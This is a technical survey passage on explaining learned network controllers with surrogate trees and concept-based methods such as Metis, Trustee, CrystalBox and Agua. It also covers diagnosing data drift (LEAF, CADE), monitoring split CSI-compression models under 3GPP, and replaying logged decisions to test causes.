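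Metis runs Pensieve on recorded network conditions, notes its choice in each state, and trains a decision tree to make the same choices. The tree makes some mistakes, and each one affects the states that follow. For example, choosing a chunk that is too large drains the buffer, and the tree may soon face states that Pensieve never reached. Metis therefore lets Pensieve take over in those states, adds its choices to the training data, and retrains the tree until it stays close to Pensieve's behaviour.

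Ordinary tree-learning algorithms count all mistakes equally. For a viewer they are very unequal: a huge chunk at a nearly empty buffer causes a long stall, while a slightly large chunk at a half-full buffer does little harm. Metis corrects for this by resampling the recorded pairs of state *s* and action *a* with probability

p(*s*, *a*) ∝ *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a′*)

where the minimum runs over all possible actions *a′*. *V*(*s*) is the total reward Pensieve can expect from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a′*) is the total it can expect if it first takes action *a′*. The difference is the cost of the worst available choice, so states in which a mistake would be expensive appear more often in the tree's training data. Resampling improved the quality of experience, a score that combines picture quality, stalls and jumps in quality, on 73% of the network traces.

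A decision tree for Pensieve can have up to 1,000 leaves, or end points, each of which specifies a bitrate. Meng and colleagues prune it with a standard method that balances accuracy against size. Pruning it to 200 leaves reduces performance by less than 0.6%. An operator can then deploy the tree instead of the neural network, and in their tests the tree made decisions up to 27 times faster. If deployed, the tree would be the controller, so its rules would explain every decision exactly. Few people can keep 200 rules in mind, but they can look up the one that applied to a given decision.

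The top two levels of the tree split on the bitrate of the previous chunk, which existing hand-written controllers did not do. Meng and colleagues therefore rewired Pensieve's neural network so that this input feeds directly into the output layer. The new version scored 5.1% higher on average on the test set and needed 550,000 fewer training epochs to match the old one, which saved 23 hours on their machines. A change based on the tree improved the controller, which is better evidence than a plausible-looking diagram. Rewiring another input in the same way would have shown how much of the gain depended on choosing the right one.

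Metis uses a different technique for controllers that plan for a whole network, such as one that picks routes. It gives every pairing of a route and a link a weight between 0 and 1, then lowers as many weights as it can while keeping the controller's output nearly the same. Pairings whose weights stay close to 1 are critical. On one route, the first link received 0.886 because it led onto the shortest path. The summed weights on each link correlate with the link's traffic at 0.81, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign that the explanations are reasonable. But an operator can already see which links are busy, so the correlation does little to validate the less obvious results.

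### Trustee: looking for shortcuts in security models

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI/ML for Network Security* that Metis depends on reward estimates, which a traffic classifier trained on labelled examples does not have, and that its pruning method does not account for how much traffic each rule handles. They propose Trustee, which needs only a model's outputs and its training data.

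Trustee draws a random sample of the data, trains a decision tree on the model's outputs for one part of it, and tests the tree on the rest. It adds the inputs on which the tree and the model disagree to the data for later rounds. After several rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it. It repeats this procedure to get several pruned trees and returns the one that agrees most often with the others. This step protects against a tree that reflects an unlucky sample, but not against an error that all the trees share.

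To prune the decision tree, Trustee ranks its branches by how many inputs they classify and keeps the top *k*, where the user chooses *k*. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the pruned branches often reflect quirks of the training data and that users can ignore them when trying to understand the model's most important decisions.

The pruned tree goes into a trust report, which helps an expert look for shortcuts, spurious correlations, and weakness on inputs unlike the training data. For the video classifier that learned its laboratory's address range, the tree would split on the address at the top, and a single branch would contain nearly all the video samples. An engineer would notice this even without having suspected the addresses, and could then remove the address from the data, retrain the classifier, and extract a new tree. If accuracy barely falls, some other feature carries the same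 information and should be checked in the same way.

Jacobs and colleagues report finding all three problems in published security models with public code and data. The models listed on the Trustee project's website include a neural network that detects VPN traffic, an intrusion detector, and a model that identifies a machine's operating system from its packets. The last two learned from the same public dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, so a peculiarity of its recordings could mislead both.

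As Jacobs and colleagues point out, a confirmed shortcut in the report proves that a model is untrustworthy, but finding none does not prove that the model can be trusted. A tree with very few features may indicate a shortcut, or it may mean that the task is easy and needs no machine learning. Someone who knows the network has to decide which is the case.

### CrystalBox: explaining an action by its expected effects

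Decision trees and feature attributions both describe a choice in terms of its inputs, which sometimes isn't enough to tell two choices apart. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) compares two states of a video stream with very similar histories. The controller picks medium quality in one and high quality in the other, but LIME lists the same top features for both states and both qualities: recent chunk sizes, transmission times and the buffer.

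CrystalBox instead predicts what tends to follow from each action. The reward of a network controller is usually a sum of parts that operators already care about, such as throughput, loss and latency for congestion control. The expected total reward splits in the same way:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*), with *Q*_c(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*_c(0) + γ · *r*_c(1) + γ² · *r*_c(2) + …]

Here *r*_c(*t*) is component *c* of the reward *t* steps after the action, E is the average over possible futures, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. CrystalBox predicts that high quality would lead to stalls in the first state but predicts no stall penalty in the second, so high quality is the better choice there.

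These averages depend on future conditions, so nobody can calculate them directly for a live network. CrystalBox learns to predict them by running the controller in a simulator that replays logged conditions. In some runs the controller chooses every action, while others begin with an action it might not have chosen, so that the predictor is also trained on the alternatives. Patel and colleagues compare the predictions with the rewards that the controller collects on traces kept out of training. This test is more demanding than measuring a tree's fidelity, because a prediction can fail if it is wrong about how the simulated network responds.

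The predictions still describe average outcomes under the logged conditions. If the live network has changed, both the controller and CrystalBox may predict smooth playback where viewers get stalls. The predicted rewards also may not be the reason for the controller's choice. When CrystalBox predicts a clearly better result for an action the controller did not choose, the controller has probably made a mistake, but the engineer must look elsewhere for the cause.

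### Agua: explaining decisions through concepts

Even a pruned decision tree can be hard to read. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gelato, the streaming controller that reduced stalls on the Puffer platform. Gelato picks a low bitrate although the viewer's buffer is recovering, and an operator wants to know why. Trustee's tree for Gelato has 195 decision nodes and is 13 levels deep. Pruning reduces it to 61 nodes on 10 levels, but the path for this one decision still passes through seven nodes, which test the buffer, the size of an earlier chunk and the quality of upcoming chunks at different moments. An engineer can follow each test without understanding the overall reason for the decision.

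Agua's explanations use concepts, each of which can combine several features over time. Its surrogate model has the form

*f′*(*x*) = *W*ᵀ δ(*x*) + *b*

where *x* is the controller's input, δ(*x*) indicates how strongly each concept is present, and *W* and *b* are weights and offsets that turn the concepts into scores for the possible outputs. All the complicated processing is inside δ. The last step is a weighted sum, so an engineer can read off how much each concept contributed.

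Patel and colleagues first give a language model a survey paper on the controller's task and prompt it to list the key concepts behind each possible output. A text embedding model then converts each concept into a list of numbers. Concepts with similar meanings get similar lists, which are used to find and remove near-duplicates. An operator edits the remaining concepts. Attack detection needed few changes, but bitrate streaming needed extra concepts, and congestion control needed both filtering and adjustment. The final sets contain 16 concepts for streaming, 8 for congestion control and 10 for attack detection.

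Training δ requires inputs labelled with concepts, but no such labels exist for network data. The language model therefore describes each input by filling in a fixed template, and Agua compares the embedding of this description with the embedding of each concept. A similarity below 0.2 counts as low, from 0.2 to 0.6 as medium, and above 0.6 as high.

The function δ learns to predict these levels from the controller's internal representation, the numbers that its earlier layers compute from *x*. For streaming, it returns 48 probabilities, one for each of three levels of 16 concepts. Low levels have their own weights, so the absence of high throughput can count as a reason. Patel and colleagues then fit *W* and *b* to the controller's outputs, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The controller stays unchanged, and explaining a new decision does not involve the language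 model.

To explain a chosen output, Agua multiplies each probability by its weight for that output, then rescales the products so they are all positive and add up to the output's probability. This makes the chart easy to read, but a concept that counted against the choice appears only as a very short bar.

### What "Extreme Network Degradation" explains

The leading concept in the explanation of Gelato's low bitrate was "Extreme Network Degradation", with a small contribution from "Recent Network Improvement". Patel and colleagues checked this against the inputs and found that the time to deliver a two-second chunk had risen from one second to three and then fallen to two, which fits both concepts. The operator had expected the recovering buffer to matter more, but Gelato gave throughput more weight.

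Agua's explanation is much easier to understand than seven nodes of a decision tree. The concept only summarises the numbers that the controller received, although it sounds like a diagnosis of the network. If a faulty player update had inflated the reported delivery times on a healthy link, Agua would probably have given the same explanation.

Agua can also explain an output that the controller did not choose, which Patel and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation. For example, Gelato would have favoured medium quality if "Moderate Network Throughput" and "Avoiding Large Quality Fluctuations" had been more prominent and high throughput had been absent. The explanation identifies the bitrate the surrogate would have favoured, but does not predict whether the viewer would have had a better picture or another stall.

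Agua reproduces its controllers' outputs more often than Trustee does. The table gives fidelity as the share of test inputs on which surrogate and controller chose the same output:

| Controller | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned | Agua with Llama 3.3 | Agua with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (bitrate streaming) | 94.6% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Aurora (congestion control) | 21.5% | 23.5% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
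| LUCID (attack detection) | 99.1% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

Trustee's tree for Aurora, a controller that can change a sender's rate to anywhere from half to double its current value, is wrong so often that it explains almost nothing. But the comparison favours Agua for a reason unrelated to concepts, because δ starts from the controller's internal representation, where much of the computation is already complete, whereas Trustee's tree works from the raw inputs.

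Patel and colleagues also varied the number of concepts. With very few, fidelity was no better than always guessing the most common output. It rose with more concepts, then levelled off. More concepts also give the surrogate more numerical inputs, which could raise fidelity regardless of what the concepts mean. Training the surrogate with meaningless concepts would show how much of the fidelity comes from their content.

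### Debugging, retraining and robustness

Patel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help to fix a controller by applying Agua to Aurora, whose sending rate swung up and down although network conditions looked stable. Agua's explanations over time showed "Rapidly Increasing Latency" whenever the rate dropped sharply, so the researchers concluded that Aurora had too little information about latency. They added average latency as a feature, lengthened the history from 10 steps to 15, lowered the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000075, and encouraged more exploration in training. The new controller's sending rate stayed close to the link's full capacity.

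The explanation pointed the engineers in a useful direction, but they made four changes at once, and any of the four could have stopped the swings. Two of them changed the training procedure and were unrelated to latency as an input. The latency may also have been real. A sender that transmits too fast fills the queue at the bottleneck, which raises latency, and a controller that reacts strongly will then cut its rate and start again. In that case, Aurora was helping to cause the condition that explained its behaviour. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Agua does not capture this loop between controller and network.

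Gelato was originally trained on Puffer sessions recorded in April and May 2021. Judging by the top three concepts of each session, volatile throughput and rapidly depleting buffers had become more common by June 2024, and extreme degradation less common. Retraining Gelato on the sessions whose concepts had become more common gave better quality of experience than retraining it on all the new data, both overall and on slow connections. The version retrained on all the new data had not caught up after more than 10 million training steps.

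This shows that selecting sessions helps, but it is less clear whether concepts are the best way to select them. Drawing slow and fast sessions equally often had already improved controllers on Puffer without any concepts, so a comparison with that simpler rule would be more informative than one with no selection.

*Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024), the workshop paper that preceded Agua, reports a smaller trial in which Gelato was retrained on sessions with extreme degradation. Retraining improved results in those conditions and when the buffer was stable, but made them slightly worse when the buffer was depleting rapidly. Average quality over all sessions stayed about the same, so an operator who checked only the average would have missed the decline.

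Because a language model supplies the training labels, Patel and colleagues tested how stable the labels are. They had the model describe the same input repeatedly and measured what share of the overall top five concepts reappeared in each description's top five. The share was above 80% in all three applications, both with and without about 5% noise added to the inputs. With that noise, the finished explanations kept nearly 90% of their top five concepts.

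High figures are easier to reach by chance when there are fewer concepts. Five concepts drawn at random from streaming's 16 would include 31% of any given top five on average, compared with 63% for congestion control's eight, so a result of 80% is much less impressive for congestion control. The score also doesn't reflect the order within the top five, although engineers are likely to act on the first concept or two.

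Stable labels can still be wrong, so Patel and colleagues described 16 streaming inputs by hand to check the language model's descriptions. The model's descriptions recovered more than 72% of the top five concepts from the human descriptions. This is well above chance, but 16 inputs are too few to show how the model performs under unusual conditions.

### How much of the model the concepts cover

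A surrogate can reproduce a controller's outputs while its concepts leave out most of what the controller has learned. In 2026, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst proposed a way to detect this in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*. They represent each concept as a direction in the space of the model's internal representations and ask how much of the variation lies along those directions:

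κ = Σ ‖*ẑ*ᵢ − *μ̂*‖² / Σ ‖*z*ᵢ − *μ*‖²

Here *z*ᵢ is the internal representation of input *i*, *ẑ*ᵢ is the part of it that the concept directions can express, and *μ* and *μ̂* are their averages over all inputs. The value is 1 if the concepts cover all the variation and 0 if they cover none.

For Agua's concept sets, κ was 13.3% for bitrate streaming, 8.7% for congestion control and 12.7% for attack detection. Niedermayer and colleagues attribute these low values to the size of the representations, which have 3,096 dimensions, many of them probably noise. They therefore also calculate κ using only the directions with the most variation. Their second measure, τ\*, is the largest share of the total variance they can keep while the concepts still cover practically all of that share. They call a τ\* of at least 90% comprehensive, 70 to 90% substantial, 50 to 70% moderate, and anything lower limited.

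Congestion control reached about 76%, which counts as substantial. Streaming and attack detection reached about 58% and 63%, both moderate, though the two values are swapped between the text and the chart.

Geometry guarantees part of this second score. If only the two directions with the most variation are kept, any two concept vectors that do not lie on the same line can express every point in that plane, so κ is 1 whatever the concepts mean. Eight vectors will normally cover eight dimensions, so the τ\* for congestion control is at least the share of variance in the top eight directions, and eight random vectors would reach that minimum too. The "substantial" result may mostly reflect that the representation varies along few directions. Calculating τ\* for random vectors would show how much the choice of concepts adds.

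The lower, global scores are more convincing in this respect. Eight random directions out of 3,096 would cover about 0.26% of the variance on average, and the congestion-control concepts cover 33 times as much. The concepts capture something about these representations but leave most of the variation unexplained.

It is also uncertain which models produced these representations. Niedermayer and colleagues report the same 3,096 dimensions for three unrelated models, which would be a strange coincidence, and they often refer to embeddings produced by language models. If the vectors came from the text descriptions that Agua uses in training, the scores would measure how well the concepts cover those descriptions and reveal little about the controllers.

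Variance is a questionable measure for failures. If an internal signal is 1 during a rare fault and 0 otherwise, and it is active in 50 of 10,000 decisions, its variance is about 0.005, compared with 0.25 for a signal that is active half the time. Concepts could miss the fault signal entirely with almost no loss in κ, even if that signal determined all 50 decisions. Large variations would count heavily even if later layers do not use them. Niedermayer and colleagues recognise that their method may miss low-variance features that are critical for decisions, and suggest adding a measure of each feature's influence on the output. A more direct check would be to remove the part of the representation that the concepts do not cover and see which decisions change.

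### High fidelity and rare failures

A high fidelity score can hide a surrogate's errors during incidents, because fidelity is an average over mostly normal inputs. If a surrogate agrees with a streaming controller on 99% of 10,000 decisions, the 100 mismatches could include all 50 decisions made during an incident. At one decision per two-second chunk, that incident would span only 100 seconds of video. The surrogate would then match the controller on nearly all normal decisions but could not explain its behavior during the incident.

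If the fidelity is *F* and the incident makes up a share *q* of all decisions, the share of mismatches within the incident can be as high as (1 − *F*) / *q*, capped at 1. In the example this ratio is 0.01 / 0.005 = 2, so the surrogate could be wrong on every decision in the incident. Guaranteeing at least 45 matches out of 50 would require no more than five mismatches in all 10,000 decisions, a fidelity of at least 99.95%.

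None of the results for Gelato or Aurora comes close. Agua would produce 170 mismatches per 10,000 decisions for Gelato, at 98.3%, and 640 for Aurora, at 93.6%. Its perfect score on attack detection comes from 450 test samples, so the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 66 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

This is the worst case. If mismatches were spread evenly, a surrogate with 99% fidelity would get about one decision wrong in every two such incidents, but mismatches are probably more common in rare failures. On Puffer, fewer than 1% of recorded sessions combined a slow connection with a stall, so a surrogate trained on typical data sees few such states, and errors on them barely reduce its overall fidelity. Trustee's pruning then removes the branches that handle the fewest inputs. This is sensible for finding a shortcut that affects most traffic, but an engineer investigating a rare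 failure may need the removed branches.

Metis's resampling is better suited to analyzing failures because it gives more weight to states in which a mistake does more harm. However, it relies on the controller's expected rewards, which come from training conditions. If a broken counter makes a dangerous state look harmless, the resampling will give that state little weight.

A surrogate can match a controller perfectly on past data and still give the wrong cause for a decision. In the earlier example of two counters that agree until one fails, the controller could be 2·*x*₁ and its surrogate *x*₁ + *x*₂. If *x*₂ failed, an engineer who trusted the surrogate would blame that counter for a decision it did not affect.

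An engineer can reduce this risk by measuring the surrogate's fidelity on the incident itself. Running the controller and the surrogate on 50 logged states takes little time, and if they disagree on many of them, the explanation is not worth pursuing. If they agree, the engineer can change the suspected input in those states and run both again. Setting *x*₂ back to its healthy value would raise the surrogate's output but not change the controller's, which would show that the counter did not cause the controller's decision.

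## Tracing degradation to changed data or to one part of a model

Surrogate models and feature attributions describe how a learned component turns inputs into outputs. When an unaltered forecaster that worked well in spring does badly in autumn, an engineer also needs to know what has changed around it, which is often the data. If the model is split into two halves on different machines, the engineer must also find out which half is failing.

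### Two forms of drift

A model receives an input *x* and predicts an outcome *y*. The probability of seeing a particular pair is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*)

and drift can change either factor. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) calls a change in P(*x*) alone virtual drift and a change in P(*y* | *x*) alone real drift.

Suppose a model estimates download speed in a cell from the number of active phones. A stadium opens nearby, and on match days the cell serves 200 phones, which used to be rare. If 200 phones still get about 5 megabits per second each, only P(*x*) has changed. The model may remain accurate, or it may fail because its training data included few crowded hours. If the operator instead gives the cell more spectrum, the number of phones follows the same pattern as before, but 200 phones now get 8 megabits per second each, so P(*y*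 | *x*) has changed.

After the spectrum upgrade, the model receives the same inputs as before and still outputs 5. Any check that uses only its inputs and outputs will therefore give the same result as before, and the error shows up only when someone measures the actual speed. A speed estimate can be checked within seconds, but a six-month forecast takes six months to check, and an analyst may have to inspect a suspicious traffic flow to label it.

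The form of drift an engineer sees also depends on the model's inputs. If the cell's spectrum were one of them, the upgrade would appear as a change in P(*x*).

### From an alarm to a remedy

Diagnosis has four steps: detecting a change, finding which features or regions of the data have shifted, testing whether the shift explains the lost accuracy, and choosing a remedy.

Detectors can monitor a model's inputs or its errors. The vehicular study applies the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from a running average, to the stream of inputs. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) tests the model's errors instead. The method assumes that errors follow a normal distribution while traffic is stable, so it makes small updates while they fit that distribution and aggressive updates when they don't. Errors can reveal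 both forms of drift, but only once the outcomes are known.

Testing whether a shift accounts for the lost accuracy takes some arithmetic. Let *e*(*x*) be the model's average error at input *x* before the change, and let a prime mark the values afterwards. The average error has then changed by

Σ [P′(*x*) − P(*x*)] · *e*(*x*) + Σ P′(*x*) · [*e′*(*x*) − *e*(*x*)]

The sum with *e*(*x*) alone is the part due to the new mix of inputs. The other sum is the part due to larger errors at the same inputs.

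For example, if a model's predictions are off by an average of 2 megabits per second in quiet hours and 10 in busy hours, and busy hours grow from 10% to 30% of all hours, the new mix alone raises the average error from 2.8 to 4.4. If the measured error is 6.0, the mix accounts for half of the increase. The other half arose within quiet or busy hours, either because P(*y* | *x*) changed or because the hours in each group now differ from earlier ones in some way that the grouping ignores.

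The two parts need different remedies. Adding more busy hours to the training data would help with the new mix. If the relation has changed, old examples are misleading, and the engineer may have to discard them. The calculation also requires old errors for every region of the data, so it fails for inputs the network had never produced before.

### LEAF: locating a forecaster's errors

In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) studied drift in the records of a major US mobile carrier. The records cover one metropolitan area from January 2018 to March 2022, with 224 KPIs per base station per day. One dataset contains the same 412 base stations throughout, and another grows to 898 as the carrier expands its network. The models forecast six KPIs 180 days ahead, because operators need about that long to plan and build new capacity.

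When models that forecast downlink volume were not retrained, their error jumped in April 2020 during the Covid lockdown, fell back later that year, and rose again from March 2021 to a peak around January 2022. The pattern was similar for four families of models and for training sets covering one week to one year, so a flaw in one model is unlikely to explain it.

Regular retraining did not reliably help. Retraining every seven days cut the average error by 40% for downlink volume but raised it by 48% for the rate of dropped calls. Liu and colleagues point out that the latest data is not always the most similar to the data that follows.

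The LEAF method first looks for a change in the distribution of daily errors. It then ranks features by how much the model's accuracy depends on them, groups correlated features, and keeps the most important one from each group. It sorts the samples into bins by the value of each remaining feature and calculates the error in each bin. Finally, it drops part of the old training data and draws extra samples from the bins with large errors.

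In early 2022, the detector raised an alarm for downlink volume. The top group contained 32 features, represented by past downlink volume. Over a wide range of medium volumes, errors were more than ten times those on the training data, and the training data had no examples of the highest volumes. An engineer can see from this which examples the model lacks.

Most of the largest errors came from suburban base stations, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people moving around differently after the winter break. They link the overestimates of 2020 to people staying at home and using fixed broadband. Both accounts are plausible, but the study tests neither. The feature ranking does not explain why the network changed either, because it reflects how much the model relies on a feature, not how much that feature has changed.

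The table gives the change in average error relative to a model that is never retrained, for gradient-boosted trees and LEAF with one feature group. Negative values are improvements.

| KPI | Fixed network: retrain every 30 days | Fixed: retrain at each alarm | Fixed: LEAF | Growing network: retrain at each alarm | Growing: LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downlink volume | −29.6% | −31.8% | −32.7% | −30.8% | −32.1% |
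| Peak active users | −44.9% | −35.1% | −46.6% | −50.9% | −45.8% |
| Downlink throughput | −20.0% | −23.8% | −24.3% | −22.2% | −22.6% |
| Connection success | −35.4% | −38.4% | −38.4% | −44.0% | −43.7% |
| Dropped calls | +2.4% | −4.2% | −3.6% | −6.8% | −1.3% |
| Gaps in voice data | +3.4% | +44.6% | −6.2% | −13.2% | −2.1% |

LEAF and retraining at each alarm use the same detector, so comparing them shows what the explanation adds. In the fixed network, LEAF does better on five of the six KPIs, though on three of them by less than one percentage point. In the growing network, plain retraining does better on four of the six. A version of LEAF with several feature groups reverses most of those losses, but Liu and colleagues report results for the best number of groups for each KPI, which favours LEAF. They also write that LEAF reduces errors for every type of model, but their results include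 three increases, two for an LSTM and one for a nearest-neighbour model.

LEAF needs complete labels, which arrive late for these forecasts. An alarm in January 2022 concerns predictions from July 2021, and the operator may have been acting on them since then. Agua's concepts described the drift in Puffer's streaming sessions in more readable terms, but they did not identify what had changed the network either.

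### CADE: explaining why a sample looks new

Labeled data for security classifiers rarely arrives quickly, and attackers deliberately change their methods. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore looks for individual samples that fit none of the classes in the training data, such as malware from a new family.

CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from it. An additional training penalty pulls samples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. For a new sample, CADE measures the distance *d*ᵢ to the centre of each class *i* and calculates

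*A*ᵢ = |*d*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ| / MADᵢ

where *m*ᵢ is the median distance of that class's training samples from their centre and MADᵢ measures how widely those distances vary. If *A*ᵢ exceeds 3.5 for every class, CADE flags the sample as drifting.

To explain why it flagged a sample, CADE replaces some of the sample's feature values with those of a typical training sample from the nearest class. It searches for a small set of features whose replacement moves the flagged sample as close as possible to the centre of that class.

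Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 Android malware samples from eight families and on about 130,700 network flows containing normal traffic and three kinds of attack. They left one family or attack out of training, checked whether CADE flagged it, and repeated this for each of the others. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96 on both datasets. Transcend, an earlier detector, scored 0.80 on the malware and 0.65 on the flows, and an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 and 0.74.

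The explanations worked much better for malware than for network traffic. For a hidden malware family called FakeDoc, CADE selected about 45 of 1,340 features on average, and replacing them brought 97.6% of the samples back inside the detector's boundary. In one sample the researchers examined by hand, many of the features involved text messages, which fits FakeDoc's practice of signing victims up to paid services. For a network attack called Infiltration, CADE replaced about 16 of 83 features and cut the average distance by 80%, but only 1.4% of the flows crossed the boundary, compared with 0.4% for the best competing method.

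For nearly all of these flows, the selected features accounted for only part of the alarm. Even a complete explanation would apply only to the detector, and the classifier might ignore the features that make a flow unusual. Running the classifier on the altered flow would show whether those features affect its decision.

CADE is more convincing as a way to choose what analysts should label. A malware classifier trained on an older collection had an F1 score of 0.70 on a newer one. Adding 150 labelled samples chosen by CADE raised the score to 0.92, while 150 chosen by Transcend raised it to 0.74. This gain did not depend on establishing why the malware had changed.

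### Alarms and actual harm

Researchers have since paid closer attention to whether drift does any damage. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, note that data shifts do not always lead to failure and that needless alarms wear people out. They propose monitoring the safety of the whole system directly. Similarly, a streaming service would monitor stalls instead of unusual buffer levels.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a radio receiver, which relies on channel statistics that change as users move and interference varies. Updating these statistics too often wastes radio capacity and computation, but updating them too late causes decoding errors. In their paper on *AIEurolens*, a drift detector for 5G forecasts, Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues (2025) also criticise existing detectors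 as too sensitive to noise.

A detector can miss shifts that don't affect what it monitors. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) tested detectors on simple pictures of shapes. Detectors based on the outputs of a shape classifier mostly missed changes in where the shapes appeared, because position was irrelevant to the classifier's task. A detector based on concepts found these changes and ranked position as the most affected concept. An operator who cares only about the classifier's accuracy could safely ignore such a shift, but it might be the best clue to a faulty camera.

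### Compression models split between phone and base station

A base station with many antennas can aim its signal at a phone if it has information about how the radio channel affects that signal. The phone measures this channel state information (CSI) and reports it. An encoder in the phone can compress the report, and a decoder in the base station then turns it back into a usable description. The encoder and decoder often come from different vendors, neither of which wants to reveal its model.

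Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, describe a common quality score for such models, the squared generalised cosine similarity:

SGCS = |*ŵ*ᴴ*w*|² / (‖*ŵ*‖² · ‖*w*‖²)

Here *w* is the list of antenna weights that the phone derives from its measurements, *ŵ* is the decoder's reconstruction, and ᴴ denotes the conjugate transpose. The score is 1 if both lists point the signal in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal.

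The reconstruction is *ŵ* = *D*(*E*(*w*)), where *E* is the encoder and *D* the decoder. The same fall in the score, say from 0.9 to 0.7, could have several causes. A software update may have changed how the phone encodes its message. The base station may have loaded a decoder trained with a different encoder. Or the phone may have moved to a street with so many reflections that the short message cannot describe them.

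Kontes, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Position Paper*, want monitoring to identify which of the three is responsible, because the answer determines whether to retrain one half, switch models or turn the function off. Huang and colleagues add that a weaker signal relative to noise can make CSI predictions less accurate even if the model still suits the channel, in which case replacing the model would not help.

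A good score can be misleading too. Huang and colleagues simulated a move from small urban cells to large ones, whose channels are less complex. The score of a model trained for the small cells could rise after the move, even though a model trained for the large cells scored about 10% higher. An operator who watched only for falling scores would have kept the wrong model. Comparing the new inputs with the training data could reveal the change. The score also depends on the phone's estimate of the channel. If that estimate is wrong, the base station aims its signal badly even when perfect compression gives a score of 1.

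Swapping parts would provide better evidence. With logged values of *w* and a trusted reference pair, an engineer could test the phone's encoder with the reference decoder, and the reference encoder with the base station's decoder. If only the combination with the phone's encoder does badly, that encoder is probably at fault. If the reference pair does just as badly on the same inputs, the most likely cause is the radio environment or the measurement. The test would still miss some faults, because an encoder and decoder can each work with the reference models but fail together. It also requires reference models compatible with both vendors' products.

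### What 3GPP monitoring can separate

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes mobile network standards, studied both one-sided and two-sided models in Release 18. Release 19 then standardised support for several one-sided uses, including CSI prediction. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* makes the base station responsible for calculating the performance of a network-side model. For a model in the phone, the base station starts the monitoring and decides how to respond to the results. When only one model is involved, degradation can't come from a partner model, but it can still come from the radio environment.

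Two-sided CSI compression is part of Release 20, and work on that release is due to continue through 2027. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026), a February draft, lists performance monitoring among the things to specify. Huang and colleagues describe the schemes as still under discussion.

Companies have proposed both network-side and phone-side monitoring to 3GPP. In network-side monitoring, the phone also reports its target CSI in an existing format, and the base station can compare this with the decoder's output, though the format limits the precision of the comparison. In phone-side monitoring, the phone reports a score such as SGCS, but it normally has no access to the decoder's output. A full copy of the decoder would make the phone considerably more complex, and a simpler substitute could introduce errors. Kontes and colleagues also warn that a malicious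 phone could report false scores, which the network could not easily detect.

Some causes are easier to rule out. Release 20 plans include an identifier that shows whether an encoder and a decoder were trained with the same reference model or dataset, so the network can recognise a mismatched pair. 3GPP has also agreed to set minimum performance levels for defined test conditions. A laboratory can then use a fixed decoder to check a phone's encoder separately, although a pass is only weak evidence of how the encoder will perform in conditions outside the test.

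Even if the identifiers match and both products have passed their tests, a low score in the field does not show which half is failing, or whether either is. A 2025 draft status report to 3GPP lists as an open issue whether monitoring can "unambiguously identify individual model performance" at reasonable cost, given variations in the channel, interference, scheduling and other AI models. None of the later documents resolves this.

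### When a shift coincides with a failure

A shift in the data at the time of a failure did not necessarily cause it. If an operator tests each of 224 KPIs for drift every day, with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, the tests will raise more than two alarms a day on average even when nothing changes. If the tests were independent, about nine days in ten would have at least one false alarm. An engineer who looks for a shifted KPI on the day of an outage will therefore usually find one.

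A real shift in the data can also be a side effect of the change that caused the degradation. Liu and colleagues mention changes in KPI definitions as one source of drift. For example, a software upgrade might change how base stations count active phones and also introduce a bug that slows downloads. The phone count would shift just as speeds fell, but restoring the old way of counting would not make downloads faster.

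*Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) describes CellScope, a system that treats a sudden loss of model accuracy as a sign of trouble. The paper claims that finding the root cause is then as easy as updating the model and comparing it with the old one. This is too optimistic, because the comparison shows what the new model has learned differently, which may not be the root cause. In the upgrade example, the difference could well be a new relation between phone count and speed, which would point to the counter and not to the bug.

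Comparing base stations is more informative. If the number of phones changed at 40 base stations but downloads slowed only at the 10 that also received the new scheduling code, the number of phones is probably not the cause. This comparison works only if the upgrade reached base stations at different times or in different versions, because otherwise the operator has no unaffected group to compare with.

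## Replaying past decisions to test a suspected cause

Even without an unaffected group for comparison, an engineer can test a suspected cause by rerunning the controller on its logged inputs with that cause removed, provided the operator recorded the past decisions in enough detail. This shows fairly reliably whether the controller would have chosen differently. It is much harder to find out whether users would have had better service, because that also depends on network conditions that nobody recorded.

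### What a record has to contain

Consider again the invented player update that reports download speeds at an eighth of their true value. The engineer first runs the controller on the logged speeds and checks that it picks the logged bitrates. The engineer then multiplies the speeds by eight and runs it again. If the bitrates go up, the false speeds were responsible for the low choices. Each item missing from the record leaves a question open:

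| Recorded item | Question left open without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and its configuration | Is the engineer testing the same controller that made the decision? |
| Exact feature values the model received | Would a correct input have led to another decision? |
| Output | Does the new run reproduce the original decision? |
| Random seed | Did a different input or a different random draw change the result? |
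| Clock time, synchronised across machines | Did the decision come before the stall or after it? |
| Actions of other controllers | Did something else change the same cell or link at that moment? |

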